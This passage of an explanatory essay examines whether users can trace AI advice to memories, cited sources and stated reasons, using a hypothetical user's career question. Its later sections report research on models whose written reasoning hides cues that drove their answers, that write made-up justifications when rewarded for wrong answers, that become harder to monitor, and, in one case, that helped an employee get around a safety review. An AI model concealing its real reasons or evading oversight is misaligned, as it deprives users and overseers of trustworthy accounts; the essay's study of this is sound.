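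*OP-Bench* (2026) traces such failures to two stages. The search returned memories even when none was relevant, and the models then gave them too much weight compared with the question. Showing Ana the retrieved memories would help her catch the first kind of error. She could see that a note about travel was irrelevant to a job that involves no travel. It would help less with the second, because the list would look the same however much weight the model had given the note.

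One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI for companionship, vented to chatbots and asked them for relationship advice, and reported bad experiences with memory every three or four days. Even an accurate memory can be unwelcome. The study concludes that memory use has to fit the present situation and its emotional context, and that a user's attempt to close a subject is evidence that they don't want it brought back.

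### What ChatGPT shows its users

OpenAI began adding memory sources to ChatGPT with *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), released on 5 May. When ChatGPT draws on personal context, a "Sources" section may appear below the reply, listing items such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email. The user may be able to open an item, correct or delete it, or mark it as irrelevant. This is the documented feature closest to what Ana needs, because it links specific items to a specific answer.

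In June, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's memory works. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads many conversations and combines them into an up-to-date account of the user. People can read a summary of this account, correct it and say which subjects they want ChatGPT to raise. The change was released first to paying users in the United States.

The help page sets out what each display and control covers.

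| Display or control | What the user gets | What it omits or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files or emails that contributed to a reply | May omit factors that shaped the reply, and does not appear in shared conversations |
| Memory summary | A high-level account of what ChatGPT may use | May omit less relevant details, unsuitable ones and some that come from sources ChatGPT does not display individually |
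| "Don't mention this again" | Fewer references to the information in future | The original chat, file or email |
| Deleting a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry for personalisation | Mentions of the same information in past chats |
| Deleting a chat | Removes that conversation | A separate memory saved from it |

The gaps in Sources matter most, because Ana would probably assume the list is complete. The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* reports that only some of the chats the model searches will appear there, although OpenAI plans to make the view more complete. The help page doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses which chats to list. Ana can learn something from seeing the travel note in the list, but she can't conclude from its absence that it played no part.

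"Don't mention this again" is also easy to misunderstand. An assistant could stop mentioning Ana's dislike of travel but still take it into account, and she would lose the only sign that it affected the advice. OpenAI says the control "reduces future references to the information", which doesn't rule this out. A separate "Don't use this" control would be clearer, provided it stopped the assistant from using the information.

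To remove the information altogether, Ana would have to delete the note and the chat where she first mentioned the trips, and remove the information from the summary and any other chats, files and connected apps that contain it. If she deleted only the note, ChatGPT could infer it again from her old chats. Turning memory off doesn't delete those chats, and OpenAI says it may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Her legal right to have the information corrected is a separate matter.

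There is less evidence about what Claude and Google's Gemini show. Monteiro and colleagues note that users of the main platforms can read and delete stored memories, and Pulipaka and colleagues list both products among those that remember across sessions. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites Google help pages on Gemini's memory of past chats and its temporary chats. None of these studies describes a list of memories under individual replies in either product, but they weren't comparing such displays, so either product may still have one.

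### What people want to see

Before Sources existed, Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory (*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, 2025). Many misunderstood how it worked. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation, which could lead them to reveal more than they intended. Others thought their chats went straight into the model's training data.

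One participant complained that ChatGPT announced when it had updated a memory but "won't tell you which memory was used", and wondered whether it used all of them, a fair guess given how some assistants work. Another said that showing which memories were used was "necessary" to reduce the anxiety of dealing with a black box. The Sources feature now partly meets this demand.

Participants wanted control over both the facts they had given ChatGPT and what it inferred about them. One wanted ChatGPT to tell users what it had inferred and let them delete it. Another wanted to see how confident the system was. Sources shows where an item came from, but OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a label that separates what the user said from what ChatGPT concluded. Ana's explanation could make the difference clear by saying, "You said that three trips had tired you. The assistant concluded that travel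 stresses you."

Zhang and colleagues suggest using notes beside the reply to explain why the assistant used a memory. They also suggest that the assistant should get the user's approval before saving new memories and treat important inferences as guesses for the user to confirm. Asking the user first would have caught the travel note eight months earlier. But it would also mean frequent requests for approval, and the researchers warn that too much control can tire people out. One of their participants had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. A list under the reply is likely to be more useful to someone like that than a better settings page.

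Not everyone wants reminders that the system is looking things up. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* felt more immersed when the companion remembered things on its own. Footnotes in every message could reduce that immersion, which is another reason to keep most of the detail behind a link.

The interviews show what people ask for, but they don't show whether people would use it well. Zhang's participants were mostly young and highly educated, and several had technical backgrounds. If they misunderstood the memory, other users may well have more trouble with it.

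### A list or a profile

ChatGPT's older saved memories form a list of separate items, so Ana could read the list, find "travel stresses her" and delete it. If Sources named the same item, she could match it to the entry in her list. But an entry stays the same while the user's life changes. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, and ChatGPT still places the person there after the trip. Entries can also contradict each other, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026). The user has to notice these problems and correct the list.

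Similarly, an AI can treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a journalist describes asking ChatGPT once for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. ChatGPT has treated the journalist as someone who dislikes lentils ever since.

The synthesised profile is meant to solve this. After the trip, the background process can change "is going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July". Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, accuracy on time-sensitive questions rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked these figures, and about a quarter of the time-sensitive answers were still wrong.

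But it is harder to trace a statement in the profile to its origin. The process might combine Ana's remark about three trips with a cancelled holiday and a question about sleep, and conclude that she prefers a quiet routine, though she never wrote that in any message. The conclusion might not appear in the summary, and it could change before she next looked. If she deleted the remark about the trips, the process might still reach the same conclusion from the other two. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list, which is easier to check but less likely to be current.

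The list is not fully traceable either. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that saved memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so Ana could read the travel note but not find out what she had said to prompt it.

The Reflective Layer also combines and revises inferences from many conversations, but it keeps each one linked to the messages behind it. A company that did the same could show Ana the three remarks behind "prefers a quiet routine" and flag the conclusion for review whenever she deleted one of them. It would have to store and update many more links. When a conclusion rested on dozens of messages, the company could show the few that contributed most and the number of others. The Reflective Layer traced inferences this way for 18 people in a study, so it is unclear how well the method would work over years of conversations or how much it would cost.

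## Showing which outside sources were used

The article on burnout should be easier to show Ana than the travel note, because anyone can open a public web page. Assistants that search the web usually give links. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions to each of ten models with web search, and 93% of the answers contained at least one citation. But a linked page may not support the sentence it is attached to, and the assistant may have written that sentence without using the page.

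### How a citation gets into an answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to produce an answer with citations. In the simplest, the model answers from what it learned in training, and the software then looks for pages that agree. Other systems retrieve pages and give them to the model before it answers, but run a second search for citations once the answer is complete. A system can also give the model the retrieved pages and have it write the citations as part of the answer.

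Citations found by a search after the model has written its answer can't show where the answer came from. Citations that the model writes itself may show this, but nothing guarantees that they do. Ana would see the same link to the burnout article in every case.

Even a model that searches before answering may read little of what it finds. A search tool returns a list of titles and short extracts, and the model chooses whether to open any of the pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied this using facts that had changed since the models were trained. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search, Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of the cases in which it searched. One question, dated August 2026, was whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him in March, but Luna opened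 none of its 18 search results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

When the researchers gave Luna a fixed list of results and their own tools for opening pages, the share fell to 9.9%, so the habit seems to depend on the search software as well as the model. Across Luna and six set-ups of openly available models, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited it. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but a more direct test had a similar result. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims, and it had opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It endorsed none when the researchers put the same page in its input.

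A run record that includes tool calls lists the pages the model opened. A company could use this list to mark each link as "opened" or "search extract only", so Ana would know whether her assistant had retrieved the whole burnout article or only two lines of it.

### Existence, support and dependence

Ana can click a citation to check whether the page exists, and read the page to check whether it supports the sentence. But she can't tell from the page whether the AI's answer depended on it.

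The sources an AI cites may not exist. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important news events in Quebec, each with the address of an article. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 addresses led to an article. Another 239 were incomplete and 140 did not work. Same-day local news is probably a hard test, but a careful reader would want the article addresses Roy asked for.

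Ana will notice a dead link when she clicks it, but if the link works, she has to read the page to find out whether it contains the claim. Of the 311 articles that Roy could open, only 142 matched the chatbot's summary.

### Precision and recall

Researchers measure support in two ways. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing support that have it.

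Suppose Ana's assistant writes a longer answer about burnout and promotion. The answer contains 10 factual claims that need support. Eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claim.

- Precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%
- Recall = supported claims ÷ all claims that need support = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

Ana can use precision to judge how far to trust a link she hasn't opened, and recall to judge how much of the answer she could check by opening every link. The two can change independently. If the company removed the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 60%. Of the four unsupported claims, the two with bad citations are more likely to mislead her because they look as if someone has already checked them. The other two have no link, so she can see that they need checking.

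Both measures give every claim equal weight. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the only thing the person asked about. Its precision could still be perfect. The advice to Ana has a similar gap. The burnout article might support a claim about long hours, but it could hardly support the recommendation to wait a year, which is a judgement about her and needs reasons rather than a link.

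### What audits have found

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports significant limitations in the medical references that models give. Its method, SourceCheckup, generates medical questions and scores how well the sources in a model's answer support the answer's statements. Doctors checked the results independently. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, concludes from this work that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents before writing.

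The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study of news with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. Sourcing problems cover missing sources, unverifiable sources and sources that do not contain the claim. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

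These failures can take different forms. Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France, but its link led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. One of the others was a 2012 article about mumps. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations" because they suggest research without supporting anything.

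The test was stricter than ordinary use because the questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the journalists judged how the assistants had treated it. The products have also changed since. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems of any kind had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds. However, a Polish replication presented in January 2026 gave similar results (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*).

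The audit by Seo and colleagues is the largest of these, and its questions, which are closer to Ana's, came from 28 online communities where people ask about subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had a language model judge 761,495 pairs, each made up of a sentence and its source. With 3 out of 5 as the pass mark, the sentence failed to reflect the source in 30.6% of the pairs, which implies a precision of about 69%.

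They also checked whether each source was a suitable kind for the subject. A personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. The source was unsuitable in 27.1% of citations, and this rate nearly doubled for most models on high-stakes subjects. Blogs and social media accounted for 29.2% of the citations, companies for 21.1% and research for 8.8%. Models that did well on one test often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% and misrepresented its sources in 12.3%. If Ana's assistant is like Claude Haiku, its summary of the burnout article may be accurate, but the article may come from a company that sells courses.

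The judging model agreed well with human annotators on samples. However, the researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited pages, and the text they collected may sometimes have differed from what the model received. They believe the missing pages, often forums, would have made the results worse.

Walters and colleagues report a much lower figure for Luna, with only 2.6% of its graded answers citing a page that contradicted them. The two results are compatible because Walters and colleagues didn't count pages that merely failed to support an answer, and they mostly asked about single facts, such as which club a footballer plays for. Advice like Ana's draws on loose generalisations about work and stress, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to what she would find, even if newer models have improved on it.

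### Right citation, wrong origin

Even if the burnout article exists and the assistant reports it accurately, the assistant may have reached its conclusion without it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement. To be *faithful*, the citation must also be to a document that the model retrieved and that causally affected the statement. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. If the model produced the answer from its training and merely found a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, though the printed answer is the same as if the model had relied on the document. They call this *post-rationalisation*.

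To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered real users' questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They pasted the phrase onto the end of a different document, where it had no context and so proved nothing.
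4. They asked the question again with the altered document in the input, and checked whether the model now cited it for that phrase.

When the altered document was random, the model cited it in 12% of the answers that repeated the phrase. The figure was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited before, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. The researchers infer that the model often chooses citations by matching words, and that post-rationalisation is common.

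The first inference is easier to accept than the second. The model might have taken its answer from the original document and then added the altered one as extra support, in which case the answer did depend on a source. The 57% also comes from documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues tested one model and describe their evidence as limited. More recently, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) located components inside models that produce citations and improved citation accuracy by altering them, but only someone with access to a model's internals can do this.

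Ana can learn from a good article whether long hours raise the risk of burnout, even if the assistant didn't use that article. But if she wants to know why the assistant told her to wait, an unfaithful citation could mislead her, since the real cause may have been the travel note. A system that settles on an answer and then searches for articles that support it will also tend to find them, and Ana will not see the ones that disagree. The company could test whether the answer depended on the article by removing it and running her request again.

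### Whether people open the links

These checks only work if people click the source links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a source link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages, and an ordinary result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

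The comparison doesn't prove that summaries caused the drop, because they appeared more often for longer searches and questions, where people may behave differently anyway. The researchers also recorded at most three source links per summary, so they could have missed some clicks. Without these problems, the 1% figure would probably still be small. But many searches are trivial, and people may take more care over advice about a career.

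*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a newer but weaker figure for chat assistants, reporting that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is compatible with Pew's figure, since someone who opens one link in a hundred could truthfully say that they click. Some professionals do check sources. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, one doctor said he used Perplexity because it gives sources he can look at.

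A list of sources that few users open still has some value, because other people can use it. The EBU's journalists and Seo and colleagues could audit these products only because the answers came with links. Ana can learn from an audit how often an assistant's citations fail, but no journalist will check the advice it wrote for her alone. Unless she opens the article herself, the link may only make the advice look better researched than it is.

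A company can save users work by putting the supporting passage next to the claim, with the publisher and date, so that Ana sees the evidence without leaving the page. Ordinary software can confirm that a link works and that a quoted passage appears on the page. Checking whether the passage supports the claim is harder to automate, but a second model could compare the two and flag doubtful cases, much as the judging model did for Seo and colleagues. It would make mistakes, though probably fewer than a reader who never checks the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also recommends showing the kind of source, including the study design and population. For Ana, the label "a blog post by a company that sells management courses" would be more useful than the link, because she could take it into account without clicking.

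## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model can reach a conclusion first and then attach reasons to it, just as it can attach an article. The reasons Ana reads may therefore be true without being why the assistant told her to wait. How much she should trust them depends partly on how the assistant produced them.

### Four kinds of stated reason

Many current models write a *reasoning trace* before they answer, where they set out the problem, try approaches and settle on a reply. Researchers often call it a *chain of thought*. DeepSeek's R1 model makes the whole trace available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

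OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for developers who use its openly available models, tells them not to show the raw trace in a chat product, because it may contain harmful content or information they didn't intend to reveal, such as their instructions to the model. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead. This is a sensible precaution, but those instructions are part of what Ana needs to know. If the trace mentions that the developer wants cautious advice about work, the summary may leave that out.

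If she asks the assistant why it told her to wait, it gives a third kind of reason, an explanation written after the answer. Any chat assistant will do this on request. The model produces the explanation the same way as any other reply, and nothing forces the explanation to match what led to the advice.

The fourth kind is a template, such as "because you watched ...", with a blank that ordinary software fills in. Templates are common in video services, social media feeds and advertising, and were in use long before chat assistants.

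An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output. Researchers can't directly read what caused a language model's output, so they have to test the faithfulness of its explanations from the outside. Explanations built from templates are easier to check, because an auditor can sometimes find out what information the system had.

### Explanations in feeds and advertising

Facebook has offered a "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel since 2014. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), the panel lists the advertiser's choices, such as a location or an interest. Facebook knows what the advertiser selected, so it could make this list exact. But Andreou and colleagues audited the explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018) and found them often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

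In 2023, Facebook added a section on the user's own activity to its ad explanations. This section comes from machine-learning models similar to those that help decide who sees an ad. An auditor can't check it against an advertiser's order, so it is closer to an assistant's explanation than to the old list.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou audited TikTok's explanations for recommended videos in 2024. They used automated accounts, so they knew everything each account had done. If TikTok said it had chosen a video because of a comment, for example, and the account had never commented, the explanation would be false. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) recounts that they found many of the explanations incompatible with the accounts' behaviour.

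Later audits have looked at other questions. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) measures how much control TikTok's users have over their feeds, and *From Scroll to Sale* examines how a user's interactions and the price of the device affect the advertisements. TikTok's explanations may have changed since 2024, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings from such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The method would still suit assistants. An auditor could open an account, add a known set of memories and compare them with the reasons the assistant gives.

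### The hint test

To check reasons that a language model has written, researchers plant a cause themselves and see whether the model admits it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that option. In these cases, the cue very probably caused the change.
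4. Read the stated reasoning in those cases and count how often it admits the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a cue in which the model's reasoning cites that cue. If a cue changed 200 answers and the reasoning cited it in 50 of them, the rate would be 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always came first. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the first option in new questions too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning never mentioned the reordering, and that they wrote detailed arguments for the first option even when it was wrong.

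Those models had no special training in reasoning. In April 2025, Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues), which tested two models that did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases in which the model had used one, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that cues pointed to. The models often produced a made-up justification for the wrong answer, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Young reports that the models' reasoning mentioned using the cue less than 2% of the time.

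### What the 2026 tests found

Young ran the hint test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not reliably higher for larger models.

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 admitted the cue in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's study. This doesn't show that the model improved. Young's cues were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of admission, and DeepSeek may have updated the model.

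The measured rate of admissions depends heavily on how researchers count them. Young's main method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. His second method accepted any mention that matched a list of phrases, and used a panel of models to judge the rest. For the cue about the professor, the main method found a rate of 53.9% and the second 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the main judge classified only about half of them as treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, Ana's assistant might mention that travel tires her without telling her that this decided the advice.

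The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a cue telling the model it had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. This cue is the most like a saved memory, so an assistant that draws on past chats might also be especially likely to leave them out of the reasons it gives. However, Young tested exam questions rather than personal advice.

A model may also leave out a cue because the cue is useful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A travel note is probably more like a helpful hint than a harmful one.

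Young also compared the reasoning traces with the final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the traces included an acknowledgment of the cue, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. He calculated these rates by searching for keywords, so they are approximate. Answers to multiple-choice questions can also be very short, which may account for some of the gap. An accurate trace doesn't help Ana if she sees only the answer. Young didn't test the summaries that the main assistants show, so it is unclear how many of the acknowledgments would remain in them.

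A trace is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies that support this, but also one that calls some reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of written reasoning to task difficulty. A model multiplying two long numbers may depend on each line of its working, but it could probably tell Ana to wait a year without writing any. The trace for its advice to Ana may therefore be less faithful than the trace for the multiplication.

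### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A model's computation involves many interacting parts, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. The steps the model writes down may still have contributed to the answer.

The researchers took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. If the model then gave a different answer, its written reasoning had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. In a second check, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one small Llama model, at least half of the explanations they could check contained a step that affected the answer.

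Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer every question 128 times. If a cue was missing only because the written reasoning was incomplete, some of the other attempts should mention it. When the cue was the professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts that followed the cue. The other two models stayed below 50%. For cues in hidden labels or in marks beside the answer, extra attempts made little difference for any of the models. Incompleteness therefore seems to explain only some of the failures. Most of these experiments used small models, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

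This distinction matters to anyone studying how models work. But Ana wants to know whether an old note determined the advice, so an explanation that omits the note doesn't answer her question, even if every reason it gives contributed to the advice.

Leaving out one cause doesn't make the other stated reasons false. If the assistant tells Ana that it suggested a course because she hasn't managed people, that may be a real reason, and she may be able to correct the assistant if she has. She can still use the list of reasons, but she has to treat it as possibly incomplete.

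### Predicting what the model will do

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

In one task, a model read a description of an employee, including her pay, overtime and how often she travelled, then predicted whether she would soon leave the company and explained its answer. A second model saw that answer and a similar description with one or two details changed, and predicted what the first model would say about the changed description, once without the explanation and once with it.

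The researchers measured how much the explanation helped relative to how much it could have helped:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it. It has gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the normalised gain is 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped across 7,000 pairs of questions, with gains of 11 to 37%. The result held when reasoning traces replaced the explanations meant for users. This suggests that the reasons a model gives after its answer aren't necessarily worse than its reasoning trace.

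However, an explanation could help simply because it is sensible, even if it reveals nothing about the model that wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations still helped more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, depending on the model family. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information specific to its own decisions, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply.

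Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. The figure was around 7% for the leading models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the car was heading towards the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

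The average gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on predicting diabetes. Career advice, like moral dilemmas, involves weighing values, so the lower figure may be the better guide to Ana's case. All the tasks had two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues say extending their measure to free text is still an open problem.

People may gain less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations made 28 participants much more confident but only slightly more accurate at predicting a model's answers. They helped most when the new question depended on a criterion that the explanation had stated. Sometimes a participant abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's answer. These results don't settle how people respond to such explanations when they have to judge advice.

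### How both results can hold

The hint test checks whether the model mentions one particular cause, while the prediction test checks whether the explanation as a whole is informative. Suppose the assistant tells Ana to wait because she has never managed anyone. A friend who reads this could correctly predict that the assistant would tell an experienced manager to apply now. But if the travel note had also helped decide the advice, the same explanation would fail the hint test because it leaves the note out.

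The tests also use different cases. The hint test counts only answers that a planted cue changed, and the cues are often things a model has little reason to cite, such as a leaked answer key. The prediction test changes ordinary details, such as an employee's pay, and averages the results over all cases. A model could easily explain how it treats pay and still fail to mention the answer key.

Mayne and colleagues think the hint test will become less useful because better models will stop following the hints. But hints still worked on the models Young tested, changing between 20.2 and 44.6% of answers on average, depending on the model. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of faithful reasoning.

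Details that no researcher planted can also change a model's response. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. One user asked for a light-hearted comedy, but the model wrote a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the researchers changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the model wrote a comedy. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review because its standing instructions were to be "direct, honest, and bold".

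Karvonen and colleagues ran their main experiments without reasoning traces. When they tried reasoning models, the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even from the trace, and some traces were unfaithful. They also gave a second model three tools for reading the first model's internals, but none improved its predictions. Ana would therefore gain little from access to the internals, even with an expert's help.

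Both tests measure how good explanations are on average, so she can't use either to check the one she is reading. To check it, someone has to remove the travel note and ask the assistant again.

### Whether stated reasons are becoming more reliable

Reasoning models do better on the hint test than non-reasoning models, but newer models will not necessarily be easier to check. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, often by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

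*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study published in November, predicts that this will continue. The study measured how well models can reason without writing anything down, which increased with improvements in basic training, and how well they can control what they write, which later stages of training could increase. The researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

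In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) try to reverse the trend by rewarding a model during training when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also made reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models without this problem.

Training a model to admit when planted cues influenced it may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted cues but by only two on more general questions. Their own training used thousands of experiments on naturally occurring behaviour, and it generalised better. It made models better at answering yes-or-no questions about whether a particular change to the prompt would change their behaviour. Training them to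 explain the causes in their own words had mixed results. Ana would need those explanations more, because she can't ask about a note she has forgotten.

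## Testing what would have changed the recommendation

Removing the travel note and asking again could give Ana a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to differ for the recommendation to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people who receive automated decisions. In its example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. The applicant doesn't have to understand the lender's model to learn this.

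### The smallest change

Many different changes could reverse a decision. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one by searching for the *x′* that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- *x* is the person's actual data, such as income and savings.
- *x′* is an altered version of the data.
- *f(x′)* is the model's output for the altered data. The model itself stays the same.
- *y′* is the output the person wanted.
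- *d(x, x′)* is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
- λ sets how much missing the wanted output counts compared with the distance.

The first part of the formula is zero when the altered data produce exactly the wanted output, and the second part grows as the data change more. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*.

Which change counts as smallest depends on how *d* compares different items, such as £1,000 of income and a year of age. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that item typically varies between people, then add up the results. They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With a cruder distance, the search suggested an impossible change to one student's grade average, from 3.7 to −1.6. It left the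 grade averages unchanged when it used the weighted distance. For one black student, it found that the network would have predicted an average first-year grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28.0 on the exam and had been white.

The student can retake an exam but can't change their race. A loan applicant gains little from learning that the bank would have approved her loan if she were ten years younger, even if that is the nearest change. An *actionable* counterfactual changes only things the person can alter, such as savings. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend considering how changeable each item is, and often giving several counterfactuals rather than only the nearest.

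A counterfactual that nobody can act on may still help someone challenge a decision. The law student's explanation, for example, shows that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts that the decision depends on.

For Ana, the most useful counterfactual may be about the assistant's record of her life, because she can correct a note that misdescribes the three trips but can't undo the trips.

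### From numbers to notes

The formula needs numbers, but Ana's assistant works from text. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between "travel stresses her" and "was tired after three trips in a month". It is simpler to leave out a whole item and run the system again, which researchers call *ablation*. The distance can then be the number of items left out.

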